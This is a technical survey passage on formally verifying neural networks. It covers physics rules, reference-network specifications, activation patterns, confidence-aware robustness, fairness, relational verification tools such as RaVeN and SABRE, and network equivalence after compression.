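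Products of two different variables get similar bounds. A simpler example shows where the method can fail. Suppose a network predicts the speed of a slowing wheel as y = 0.9v, and the wheel's energy is the square of its speed. The rule y² ≤ v² is obviously true. For v between 1 and 4, y lies between 0.9 and 3.6, so step 3 allows s to be as large as 4.5y − 3.24. At v = 2 this limit is 4.86, although the true value of y² is 3.24. Since 4.86 exceeds v² = 4, the method can't rule out an increase in energy. If you split the range at v = 2, the largest energy changes the method allows are about −0.14 on the lower part and −0.58 on the upper part. Both are negative, so the method proves the rule.

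Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) states the pendulum rule for every possible state. Qin and colleagues checked a weaker version on a 120-parameter network, covering only a small box around each test state. With boxes of radius 0.02, they proved the rule for 70.00% of the test states. A search over a grid of 239,000 points found no violation for 73.98%, so at this size the relaxation failed to prove the rule for few of the states where it might hold, though a grid can miss violations between its points.

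They report that the gap between the two methods grew to 22.05 percentage points at radius 0.06. This is inconsistent with the 64.16% of states for which they report proving the rule at that radius, apparently for the same network. A rule that holds on a large box also holds on any smaller box inside it, so the grid search can't have passed more than 73.98% of the states at 0.06, and the gap can be at most about 10 points.

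Qin and colleagues proved the rule for 64.16% of states for a network whose training penalized energy errors, but for only 34.53% for a second network. The second network was slightly better at predicting a single step, but over 200 steps its pendulum kept swinging, while the first network's came to rest as a real one would. They conclude that verification can reveal faults that ordinary test scores miss. This is plausible, but their evidence for the pendulum is one plotted trajectory.

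The same approach works for rules about probabilities. The softmax function converts a classifier's score y_j for each class j into a probability by dividing e^(y_j) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Qin and colleagues wanted a rule that treats mistaking a car for a truck as less serious than mistaking it for a cat. They assigned a distance to every pair of classes and required the expected distance from the true class to be at most 0.23. For a CIFAR-10 network with 860,000 parameters and changes of up to 6/255 per pixel, less than 0.9% of the test images were left with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

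However, the threshold is very permissive. The paper's distance between a car and a cat is 0.28, so a network could give a picture of a car an 82% probability of being a cat and an 18% probability of being a car, and still satisfy the rule.

### Conditions that another network computes

None of this helps with a rule such as "if the image shows a stop sign, the car brakes", because no formula defines a stop sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to let a second network decide. Let f be the network that drives the car and let g be a reference network that someone has trained to detect stop signs. The rule becomes

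for all x, g(x) = "yes" implies f(x) = "decelerate".

The verifier receives both networks in one query and gives them the same image x. Every unit in either network gets its own variable and equation, as in the translation to a mixed-integer program. To search for a counterexample, the verifier adds the conditions that g outputs "yes" and that f outputs a command other than "decelerate". Since g is fixed, one image is enough to show a violation, so the rule is still a trace property. Xie and colleagues had to modify Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to accept several networks, which VNN-LIB 2.0 now allows directly.

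A proof of this rule guarantees that f brakes whenever g detects a stop sign. If g misses a sign behind a branch, the proof doesn't cover that image, and the car may drive on. If g mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, the rule requires the car to brake for the balloon. Mistakes that the two networks share are especially dangerous, because the verifier finds no disagreement. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks.

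The experiments used classifiers for handwritten digits and German traffic signs, not a network that drives a car. The classifiers had at most 105 hidden units, and the traffic sign images were shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. One rule required f to give the same class as a reference network trained to detect only that class. Another required f to be confident on typical images, and a third compared two networks.

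Of the 2,200 verification tasks, the tool proved 50, covering the class rule for all the traffic-sign networks. It found counterexamples for all the other tasks except one, which was reported as a timeout. The counterexamples are unsurprising because Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to obey the rules. The 50 proofs are hard to interpret because the class rule is also true if g never answers "yes", and the paper gives no accuracy figures for the reference networks.

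The counterexamples were more useful. For the rule about typical images, g was an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which it usually does badly for unfamiliar inputs. The rule applied only to images that g reproduced closely. Xie and colleagues show counterexamples to this rule that resemble digits. When they removed the autoencoder, they found no counterexample that looked like an image from the dataset, and many were random noise.

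Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, had earlier tried a related method on a network from the carmaker Audi. That network takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. Their reference network, which detects whether the road bends to the right, takes its input from a late layer of the Audi network instead of from the image. The verifier can then skip the earlier layers and only has to check whether any values in the late layer make the reference network detect a right bend while the remaining layers steer the car left.

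Many values in that layer would never occur on a real road. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the layer's values on the training images, which came from a section of the German A9 motorway, and limited the proof to the ranges they observed. If a unit's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes they will stay in that range. A monitor in the car has to check this assumption and warn when a value falls outside its range. Separate ranges for each unit were often too loose for a proof, so in some cases the researchers also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring units' values.

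Under these assumptions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and suspected that the problem lay in the network itself. For a condition about vehicles in adjacent lanes, the reference network did little better than random guessing, probably because the late layers had already discarded this information.

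The proof also assumes that the reference network makes no mistakes. If γ is the probability that the road bends right and the reference network fails to detect it, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. Cheng and colleagues report no value for γ. Their design also makes shared mistakes more likely than Xie and colleagues' method does. If glare hides the bend from the early layers, the reference network and the steering output both depend on the same faulty values. The monitor may not detect the problem, because those values can still lie within the recorded ranges.

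A simulator avoids the need to recognise anything. Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose to include the program that generates the images in the query. The simulator r takes a list of settings s, such as the weather and the position of each pedestrian, and produces an image r(s). The rule is then

for all s, Φ(s, f(r(s))),

where Φ is the required relation between the settings and the network's output. The settings already record where the pedestrians are, so Φ can refer to them directly. Girard-Satabin and colleagues used this method to verify a toy version of a car's perception system.

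The proof covers every image the simulator can produce, including ones nobody has generated, but not images of real pedestrians who look different from the simulated ones. The verifier also needs the simulator in mathematical form, and a realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of settings.

### Regions defined by hidden units

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) looked for regions inside the network they were verifying. They found that images of the same class tend to switch the same hidden units on and off, even if their pixels differ a lot. For example, one test image of a 1 differed from its nearest training image by 0.53 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But changing the training image's pixels by at most 0.2 could make the network misread it. Any ball around the training image large enough to contain the test image also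 contains this error, so no verifier can prove the ball safe.

They replace the ball with an activation pattern, which specifies some units that must be on and others that must be off. All other units are free. To find the pattern for a class, they run the training images of that class through the network and choose a threshold δ, such as 0.99. A unit must be on if at least a fraction δ of the images switch it on, and off if at most a fraction 1 − δ do.

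One example is a network with six hidden units and ten training points in one class. Eight points produce the states (on, off, off, on, off, on), and the other two produce the same states except that the second unit is on. With δ = 1, the second unit can be on or off, so all ten points match the pattern. With δ = 0.8, the second unit must be off, so two of the points no longer match. Lowering δ adds requirements and makes the region smaller.

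The property to verify is then that every input matching a digit's pattern is classified as that digit. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this because it can refer to hidden units. The pattern also makes the proof easier, since the verifier doesn't have to consider both cases for a ReLU whose state the pattern fixes.

For the digit 1, Geng and colleagues report the following coverage of the MNIST test set, which contains 1,135 images of a 1:

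| δ | Images of a 1 that match | Images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

With δ = 1, the verifier found counterexamples. With δ = 0.99, it proved that the network answers 1 on every input that matches the pattern, however far that input is from any known image. The proof therefore covers 84% of the unseen images of a 1. Balls of the sizes that verifiers could handle, drawn around the training images, cover none of them. The largest radius in the 2021 competition's benchmarks was 0.05, and any two images of the same digit were further apart than that.

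The abstract gives the 84% as a result for MNIST, but it applies only to the digit 1, whose images vary the least. The patterns for all ten digits at δ = 0.99 match 78% of the test set, but the paper reports a proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1.

Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with balls. They took seven MNIST images for which the competition's balls contained known errors, and considered only the inputs in each ball that matched the pattern. With δ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.3, they could prove the new property for six of the seven. The errors are still in the balls, but it doesn't cover them because they don't match the pattern.

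They describe the pattern for the digit 1 as, to some extent, a "reasonable machine-checkable definition" of that digit, which is too generous because the pattern comes from the network whose correctness is in question. If a badly written 7 matches the pattern, the proof guarantees that the network will misread it as a 1. Some matching images don't show a digit at all, and retraining the network would require a new pattern. The proof may be more useful for checking individual answers. After the network has classified an image, it is easy to check whether the image matched the pattern. If it did, every other image with that pattern must get the same answer.

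### Rules about confidence

All the properties so far treat a classifier's answer as simply right or wrong. Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, return to small balls around known images but take the network's confidence into account, meaning the softmax probability of a class. They define three variants of local robustness:

- **Relaxed robustness** ignores wrong answers with a confidence below a threshold τ.
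- **Strong robustness** requires the correct class to win with a confidence above a threshold throughout the ball, if the network was confident about the original image.
- **Smoothness** requires the confidence in the original class to change by less than a stated amount.

They replace the confidence with the gap between the two highest scores because softmax contains exponentials. If the gap is d, the confidence in percent is at most 100/(1 + e^(−d)), because the other classes can only lower it. An answer with a gap below ln 4 ≈ 1.39 therefore always has a confidence below τ = 80%. The verifier only has to prove that no wrong class leads all the others by 1.39 or more, which is a combination of linear inequalities. Others have used a similar bound for global robustness, which the next section covers.

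The method is sound, but some of the counterexamples it reports are not real. With ten classes, a wrong class can score 1.39 higher than every other class and still have a confidence of only 31%. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its confidence can be as low as 0.4%. Users can easily check each counterexample by computing its actual confidence.

Most verifiers work best when Q is a simple condition, so Afzal and colleagues move the complicated part into extra layers at the end of the network. For example, a layer can compute ReLU(a₁) + … + ReLU(a_k), which is zero exactly when a₁ to a_k are all at most zero. Conditions that mix "and" with "or" need a small margin of error. With the paper's settings, a counterexample may miss one of the original inequalities by up to 0.0002. Any verifier can use the extended network without changes to its code.

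They ran 8,870 instances, mostly with α,β-CROWN, on networks ranging from 512 ReLUs to the very large VGGNet16. For ordinary robustness on VGGNet16, the tool proved 6 of 18 instances, found one counterexample and ran out of time on 11. With τ at 90%, the counterexample no longer counted and the tool proved that instance, but it still ran out of time on the other 11. The counterexample contradicts the tool's 18 proofs for the same network in the 2026 competition, unless the two checks used slightly different conditions.

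The thresholds are hard to compare across networks. The MNIST networks had a confidence below 57% on every original image, and about 23% in the two examples that Afzal and colleagues show, although both answers were correct. A threshold of 80% probably allows almost any mistake by such a network, so a proof of relaxed robustness gives little information about it.

Raising the threshold τ, even to 98%, did not change the results on the traffic-sign networks. The tool found counterexamples for 42 of 45 instances and ran out of time on the other three. One of these networks classified an 80 km/h speed limit sign correctly with 100% confidence. After a change of at most 5/255 per pixel, it classified the sign as a 120 km/h limit with 99.99% confidence.

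## Properties that compare several runs or several networks

Every rule in the previous section applies to a single run of the network. A bank that must treat similar applicants alike needs a proof about pairs of runs, and the proof must also cover applicants unlike any in the bank's records.

### Four properties of pairs

Let X be the domain, meaning all the inputs the network might receive. For the bank's network f, X is a box, because each feature of an application has a lowest and a highest possible value. Each of these properties must hold for all x and x′ in X:

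- **Monotonicity in feature i:** if x_i ≤ x′_i and all other features are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).
- **Global robustness:** if |x_j − x′_j| ≤ ε for every feature j, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.
- **Lipschitz continuity with constant K:** |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · max_j |x_j − x′_j|.
- **Individual fairness:** if |x_j − x′_j| ≤ ε_j for every feature j, then x and x′ get the same decision.

Lipschitz continuity with constant K implies global robustness for every ε, with δ = Kε. Every ReLU network is Lipschitz continuous for some K, so the guarantee is useful only if K is small enough.

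The fairness formula comes from *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) and can be adapted by adjusting the tolerance for each feature. If the tolerance is zero for everything except sex, the formula requires that changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision. A bank can satisfy this version by deleting sex from the application form, even if the network then infers it from other features. For this reason, *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) calls a closely related criterion "overly simplistic". Verifying group fairness, which compares approval rates between groups, requires the methods in the next section.

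### Two copies as one network

Khedr and Shoukry turn individual fairness into a standard query by building a product network out of two copies of f. If a layer of f has weights W and biases b, the same layer of the product network has

```
weights:  [ W  0 ]      biases:  [ b ]
          [ 0  W ]               [ b ]
```

The zeros keep the copies separate, so x passes through one and x′ through the other. Extra units then compute the size of the difference a between the two results, using |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). P is the condition that x and x′ lie within the tolerances, and Q is the condition that |a| is zero (or at most δ, for global robustness).

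Boetius and Leue generalise this with two auxiliary networks, one that generates the inputs to compare and one that checks the outputs. Nobody trains these networks. An engineer constructs them so that they compute the required conditions exactly. For monotonicity in income, the combined network could work like this:

1. The input is an application x and a second income v, each within its permitted range.
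2. The first auxiliary network produces two applications that are identical to x except for the income. One has the smaller of the two incomes and the other has the larger.
3. Each application passes through its own copy of f.
4. The second auxiliary network subtracts the score for the smaller income from the score for the larger one.

The network f is monotone exactly when the final number is never negative. Minimum and maximum can be built from ReLUs, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b). They can also express "and" and "or", because "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0" is equivalent to min(a, b) ≥ 0, and "a ≥ 0 or b ≥ 0" is equivalent to max(a, b) ≥ 0. For global robustness, the first auxiliary network receives x and a list of changes between −ε and ε, adds the changes to x, and clips the result to the domain.

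The steps above depart from Boetius and Leue's example of monotonicity, which also lets the two inputs differ in every other feature. Taken literally, their version is too strong. If two applicants have the same income, neither score can be higher than the other, so the score could depend only on income.

The translation is exact, so a verifier that is sound and complete for standard queries is also sound and complete for these properties. Boetius and Leue ran no experiments, but they noted that α,β-CROWN already accepted networks of this shape. In VNN-LIB 2.0, users can declare the copies directly.

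Khedr and Shoukry ran experiments on networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units each. The networks make predictions about people from four widely used datasets: Adult (who earns more than $50,000 a year), German (credit risk), COMPAS (which defendants will reoffend) and Law School (law students). Khedr and Shoukry divide each domain into partitions, one for every combination of categorical feature values, and report the percentage of partitions without a counterexample.

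They also trained a second set of networks to be fairer, by adding an upper bound on |f(x) − f(x′)| to the quantity that training minimises. These are the results for the property that changing only the sensitive attribute never changes the decision:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training | Fair partitions, ordinary training | Fair partitions, fair training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
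| Adult | 84.55% | 82.33% | 1.77% | 97.86% |
| German | 75.30% | 72.66% | 14.81% | 92.59% |
| COMPAS | 68.30% | 65.08% | 47.22% | 100.00% |
| Law School | 87.60% | 84.90% | 34.16% | 70.10% |

The improvement is large for a loss of two to three points of accuracy. A single pair is enough to fail a partition, and a combination of features that almost nobody has counts as much as a common one, so the 1.77% for Adult doesn't mean that the first network treats 98% of people unfairly.

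Khedr and Shoukry also prove that a network is fair if the added bound reaches zero during training. The theorem is correct but not useful, because the bound they write down omits the condition that x and x′ are similar. It limits the difference in score between any two people in the domain, so it can reach zero only if everybody gets the same score. The evidence for fairness therefore comes from the verification after training.

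### The decision boundary

The most obvious definition of global robustness for a classifier requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class. Almost no useful classifier can satisfy this. If the domain is a box of continuous features, only a network that gives every input the same class does. Suppose the bank's network rejects application a and approves application b. If we divide the straight line from a to b into steps shorter than ε, the answer must change at some step, and the applications at the two ends of that step are a counterexample.

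Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that partitioning by categorical features avoids only part of this problem. Within a partition, varying the continuous features still can't change the answer.

This affects Khedr and Shoukry's second fairness property, which also treats people as similar if their numerical features differ slightly. In one of their tests on Adult, with a tolerance of 0.03, they found no violations near the training examples, but only 65.98% of partitions passed. They conclude that local checks can hide unfairness. That may be so, but by the argument above, any partition in which the network gives both answers must fail, and a network that approves people above some income and rejects those below it isn't necessarily unfair.

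The argument also implies that a single network would have the same percentage at every tolerance above zero. The reported percentage is 6.56% at a tolerance of 0.02, 65.98% at 0.03 and 6.40% at 0.05, so the rows probably come from different networks. After fair training, 100% of the Adult partitions passed this property. If the proofs are right, that network's decisions no longer depend on age or working hours.

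One fix, which Boetius and Leue take from Klas Leino and colleagues, is to give the classifier an extra answer that means "not robust here". A pair of inputs then counts as a violation only if the two get different classes and neither gets the extra answer.

### Stability only for confident answers

Athavale and colleagues use the network's confidence in its answer instead. Their version of global robustness is

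for all x, x′: if x and x′ are close and conf(f(x)) > κ, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

The answer may now change between a and b, as long as the confidence is at most κ on both sides of the change. In other words, no confident answer may lie within ε of a decision boundary. The fairness version is the same, except that x and x′ must differ in the sensitive attribute.

They verify this property with a product network in Marabou. Like the rules about confidence in the previous section, their method replaces softmax with bounds based on d, the gap between the two highest scores. With n classes, the confidence lies between

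1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−d)) and 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Both bounds have the same S-shaped curve, which they approximate with 35 straight segments.

Apart from the small error of the segments, the two bounds can differ by at most (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To guarantee the property above a confidence of κ, the verifier has to prove it for approximate confidences above κ minus this error. The soundness proof also assumes that the approximate confidence exceeds 0.5, so with ten classes κ would have to be at least 1, and the method can't guarantee anything about a classifier for the ten digits. Athavale and colleagues say the method is limited to two to five classes.

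They tested it on the same four datasets, with networks of up to 50 neurons. For the German credit network, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. A binary search for this threshold took 45 seconds. They report that the other three networks are robust above a confidence of 0.5 and that each proof took at most 50 seconds.

The COMPAS and Adult results are weaker than they look. The COMPAS network has three classes, so the soundness theorem covers only confidences above about 0.67. The Adult network is 77% accurate, compared with about 85% for Khedr and Shoukry's. Roughly three quarters of the people in Adult earn less than $50,000, so a network that always predicted this would be almost as accurate and perfectly robust.

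The fairness results are more informative. Athavale and colleagues proved that sex and age don't change the German credit network's decisions above a confidence of 50%. Each proof took about ten seconds. The COMPAS network was unfair with respect to ethnicity. In one counterexample, it was 96.9% confident about a defendant but gave a different answer for a similar defendant of another ethnicity. They could prove it fair only above a confidence of 99.9%, and the proof took 171 minutes. Between 96.9% and 99.9%, the approximation of softmax is too coarse to determine whether the network is fair.

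As with relaxed robustness, a network that is rarely confident can satisfy the property trivially. The proof also doesn't show that the network's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy.

### Why separate copies give loose bounds

Duplicating the network is exact, but bound propagation on the combined network can be very imprecise. For example, if f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) on [0, 1] and two inputs are at most 0.1 apart, interval bounds put both outputs in [0, 1], so they allow an output difference of 1. The true maximum is 0.2, which occurs at inputs 1 and 0.9, where the outputs are 1 and 0.8.

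The intervals don't record that the inputs are close. Straight-line bounds do, but they lose much of this information at the ReLU. The line above the ReLU is x here, so these bounds allow an output of 0.6 for the input 0.6 and 0 for the input 0.5. They prove only that the outputs differ by at most 0.6.

Splitting the input range tightens the bounds slowly. If you cut the range of x into pieces of width w, interval bounds on each piece allow a difference of up to 2w + 0.2. Proving that the difference never exceeds 0.21 takes about 80 pieces, even for a network with one input.

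Interval bounds computed separately for each copy of the network may never prove monotonicity. If both inputs lie between 0.7 and 0.71, both outputs lie between 0.4 and 0.42, so the bounds allow the larger input to have an output that is 0.02 lower. Splitting the input range into smaller pieces shrinks this possible drop but never makes it zero. A complete verifier can still finish by splitting on the ReLUs, but the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs.

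### Tracking the difference

A better method is to compute bounds on the difference itself at every layer. Write Δ for the value in one copy minus the corresponding value in the other. In the example:

1. At the input, Δx lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. The affine step multiplies the difference by 2, and the constant −1 cancels out. The difference is now between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the output difference also lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

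This gives the exact answer without any splitting. RaVeN, a verifier from 2024, applies this idea to whole networks. It computes bounds for each copy and for the difference between them, and uses each set of bounds to tighten the other. For example, if a ReLU is off in both copies, the difference between its outputs is zero, and if it is on in both, that difference equals the difference between its inputs.

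When neither copy's ReLU is certain to be on or off, RaVeN needs an approximation, which Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe in detail. Let Δz be the difference before the ReLU, with a range from l below zero to u above it, and let Δy be the difference after the ReLU. The true Δy always lies between 0 and Δz. The approximation allows everything between two straight lines:

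l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δy ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

These lines are exact at the ends of the range and loose in the middle. With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the upper line is Δz/2 + 0.1. If Δz = 0, both copies of the ReLU receive the same input, so Δy must be 0, but the upper line allows values up to 0.1.

A network with two inputs between −1 and 1 shows how this adds up. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

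and let each input change by at most 0.1. Each ReLU's input can then change by 0.2. Adding the two upper lines gives

(Δx₁ + Δx₂)/2 + 0.1 + (Δx₁ − Δx₂)/2 + 0.1 = Δx₁ + 0.2,

so the method proves only that the output changes by at most 0.3. The true maximum is 0.2.

### Splitting on the difference

Branch and bound can remove this kind of looseness, but the verifier has to choose what to split on. RABBit, also from 2024, splits on whether individual ReLUs are on or off, as ordinary verifiers do. It is designed for universal adversarial perturbations, where a single change fools the network on several inputs.

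Fukuda and colleagues propose to split on the sign of Δz instead. Their tool, SABRE, was released in August 2026. If Δz ≥ 0, then Δy lies between 0 and Δz, and if Δz ≤ 0, it lies between Δz and 0. Neither case needs the looser lines. In the example with two inputs, this gives four cases:

- If both differences are at least zero, the output rises by at most (Δx₁ + Δx₂) + (Δx₁ − Δx₂) = 2Δx₁ ≤ 0.2.
- If only the first is positive, the second ReLU can't add anything, so the output rises by at most Δx₁ + Δx₂ ≤ 0.2.
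- If only the second is positive, the output rises by at most Δx₁ − Δx₂ ≤ 0.2.
- If neither is positive, the output can't rise.

The same reasoning limits how far the output can fall, which proves the exact bound.

A real network has thousands of differences that SABRE could split. At each step, SABRE estimates how much each possible split would tighten the final bound and picks the most promising one. The estimate takes little computation because it comes from the dual of the verification problem, a second optimisation problem whose value bounds that of the first. Here the dual's value is a sum with separate terms for each neuron, so SABRE can recalculate the terms that a split would change without solving the whole problem again.

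SABRE remains incomplete, because the sign of Δz doesn't determine Δy. For instance, suppose a network computes ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is always zero. If Δz = 0.2, the constraints still allow the first ReLU's output to change by 0.2 while the second's stays the same. SABRE can therefore split on every difference and still not prove that the network's output never changes. Splitting on the individual ReLUs would prove it.

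Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems. They ran RaVeN first and used branch and bound only on what it left unsolved. RABBit can't handle this property directly, so they built two comparison methods that split on individual ReLUs as it does. ClasIS chooses the ReLUs with a standard rule, and DualIS chooses them with estimates from SABRE's dual problem. A fourth method splits on differences at random. All the numbers for these four methods are in addition to RaVeN's:

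| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by ClasIS | Added by DualIS | Added by random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 9 | 44 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 | 27 | 44 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 | 31 | 8 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 23 | 9 |

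SABRE added 204 solved problems, about twice as many as either method that splits on individual ReLUs. Together with RaVeN's 115, the total is 319 of 817, or 39%. Random splits on differences added 116, slightly more than the 98 that DualIS added by carefully choosing among individual ReLUs. This suggests that for the smaller networks, whether you split on differences or individual ReLUs matters more than which particular difference or ReLU you choose. Random splitting did badly on the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks.

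SABRE was also faster on most benchmarks. On ACAS Xu, with a limit of seven minutes, SABRE used an average of 34% of the time limit, ClasIS 88% and DualIS 89%. On the traffic signs, with limits of half an hour to two hours, SABRE used 51%, ClasIS 61% and DualIS 67%. These averages cover all problems that at least one of the three solved.

The CIFAR-10 results contradict the paper's conclusion that splitting on differences "consistently outperforms" splitting on individual ReLUs. Most of the gap comes from the problems with the smallest distance between inputs, 1/256 per pixel, where SABRE added 5 and each of the other two added 16. At 3/256, SABRE led 8 to 4. Fukuda and colleagues explain that small input differences produce small differences inside the network, so splitting on them gains little. The CIFAR-10 network also has many more ReLUs that could be on or off, and each split deals with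 only a small part of the looseness.

Another test used 45 problems and varied how many of the inputs could change. When an eighth of the inputs could change, SABRE solved 41 problems and ClasIS solved 39. When all of them could change, SABRE solved 24 and ClasIS solved 15. SABRE's lead grows on harder problems, though all the methods solve fewer of them.

The name "global" is misleading for the 587 image problems. Each problem's domain is a small box around one image, with a radius between 2/256 and 12/256 per pixel, and the proof compares pairs of images inside that box. Like local robustness proofs, these proofs therefore don't cover inputs that lie between the boxes. Only the ACAS Xu problems use regions that come from the system's operating conditions, and RaVeN and SABRE together solved 109 of those 230 problems.

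### Comparing two networks

Difference tracking began with the related problem of proving that a compressed network g still behaves like the original network f. The bank might, for example, test f thoroughly and then compress it by pruning (removing weights) or quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits). The same problem arises after retraining, and for networks trained with and without one person's record, which a later section covers.

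The simplest requirement is that the outputs differ by less than a fixed margin for every input in a region. The literature calls this ε-equivalence. Both networks receive the same x, so the difference starts at zero and grows only because the weights differ. In 2020, Brandon Paulsen and colleagues introduced a way to track it in ReluDiff, and then refined the approximation in NeuroDiff. If y₁ and y₂ are the values that enter a layer with weights W₁ in one network and W₂ in the other, then

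W₁y₁ − W₂y₂ = W₁(y₁ − y₂) + (W₁ − W₂)y₂.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference from this layer's weights. If the weights are equal, the second term is zero, and the rule reduces to the one for two copies of one network.

For example, let f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) and g(x) = ReLU(1.9x − 1) on [0, 1]. Bounding each network separately gives [0, 1] for f and [0, 0.9] for g, which allows a difference of up to 1. Tracking the difference directly gives 0.1x before the ReLUs, which is at most 0.1, and the ReLUs can't increase it. The true maximum is also 0.1, at x = 1.

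*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses zonotopes to bound the difference between two networks. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Values that depend on the same unknown vary together, and the verifier accounts for this when it subtracts them. The paper's tool, VeryDiff, computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the input region and tries again on each part. It is not guaranteed to settle every query.

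For ε-equivalence, the reported median speedup over other tools was more than 10 times in eight of nine comparisons and 4.5 times in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN, the reported median speedup over α,β-CROWN was more than 300 times. α,β-CROWN has no special method for handling differences between two networks, so it has to work on the merged network. These speedups depend on f and g having similar weights, so they wouldn't carry over to two networks trained independently.

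For classifiers, a small difference in scores can still change the predicted class. Top-1 equivalence therefore requires f and g to choose the same class. Proving it is coNP-complete, so finding a counterexample is as hard as for an ordinary query. But the property usually fails on any large region. For example, pruning a network shifts its decision boundary slightly, and the pruned network disagrees with the original on every input between the old boundary and the new one.

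Teuber and colleagues were surprised to find that difference tracking doesn't help to prove that two networks, f and g, choose the same class. Suppose the verifier has proved that no score differs by more than 1 between f and g. If f's two highest scores are almost equal, this bound doesn't determine which class g will choose.

They therefore adapt the confidence threshold of Athavale and colleagues, requiring the compressed network g to agree with f only where f's confidence is at least κ. The upper bound on softmax given above implies that f's highest score then leads every other score by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)), or about 2.2 for κ = 90%. If no score differs by more than 1 between the networks, g's score for that class still leads by at least about 0.2, so both networks choose the same class.

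This bound is a set of linear inequalities and needs no 35-segment approximation. Teuber and colleagues prove that it is always at least as precise as the earlier bound. On this property, VeryDiff certified 327% more queries than α,β-CROWN. The guarantee depends on f's confidence, which seems reasonable here because the bank already trusts f.

*Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation* (2024) evaluates how far a compressed network departs from the original by merging the two and computing the outputs the merged network can reach.

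*MUC-G4* (2025) tries to reuse the proof of a property of the original network to prove the same property of the compressed one, rather than proving the two networks equivalent. The original proof contains small combinations of on/off choices for ReLUs that lead to a contradiction. If they are still contradictory after compression, the verifier can skip them. These combinations carry over fairly well to quantized networks, whose ReLUs mostly stay in the same states, but the search takes longer for pruned networks. *MUC-G4* describes its running time as unsatisfactory and attributes this largely to the use of a conventional linear programming solver.

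### Cost and network size

Input splitting is much more practical for checking whether two networks are equivalent than for comparing one network's outputs on two inputs, because the two networks share the same input. Two ACAS Xu networks that receive the same encounter have five input variables between them, while one network run on two encounters has ten. Halving the range of every variable gives 32 boxes in the first case and 1,024 in the second.

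General-purpose verifiers can also check equivalence for networks of this size. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 problems in the benchmark that appears to compare two ACAS Xu networks. VeryDiff did not compete, and its reported speedups date from 2024, so its lead over current versions of α,β-CROWN may be different.

Proofs that compare two runs of one network over a whole domain are mostly for very small networks. The fairness and confidence proofs concern networks with at most about 60 hidden units, and one of these proofs took nearly three hours. SABRE's largest network has 9,518 neurons. On that benchmark, SABRE and RaVeN solved 50 of 156 problems, all of them within small boxes around known images. By comparison, α,β-CROWN handled networks as large as VGGNet16 for ordinary local robustness.

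## Properties that hold for a stated share of inputs

The proofs in the previous section fail if a single pair of inputs breaks the rule, even a pair that nobody will ever send. Many requirements are more lenient and only ask for violations to be rare. How rare they are depends on the distribution of inputs, which this section calls D (the training data had that letter earlier). Three common requirements are:

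- **Violation probability:** P[f breaks the rule on x] ≤ p, for an input x drawn at random from D.
- **Group fairness:** P[f(x) = yes | x in group A] / P[f(x) = yes | x in group B] ≥ γ. Here A is a disadvantaged group and B an advantaged one. A common choice for γ is 0.8, which is more lenient than requiring equal approval rates.
- **Accuracy:** E[s(l, f(x))] ≥ b, where D now supplies each input x with its correct answer l. The score s is 1 if f gives that answer and 0 otherwise, so its average is the accuracy.

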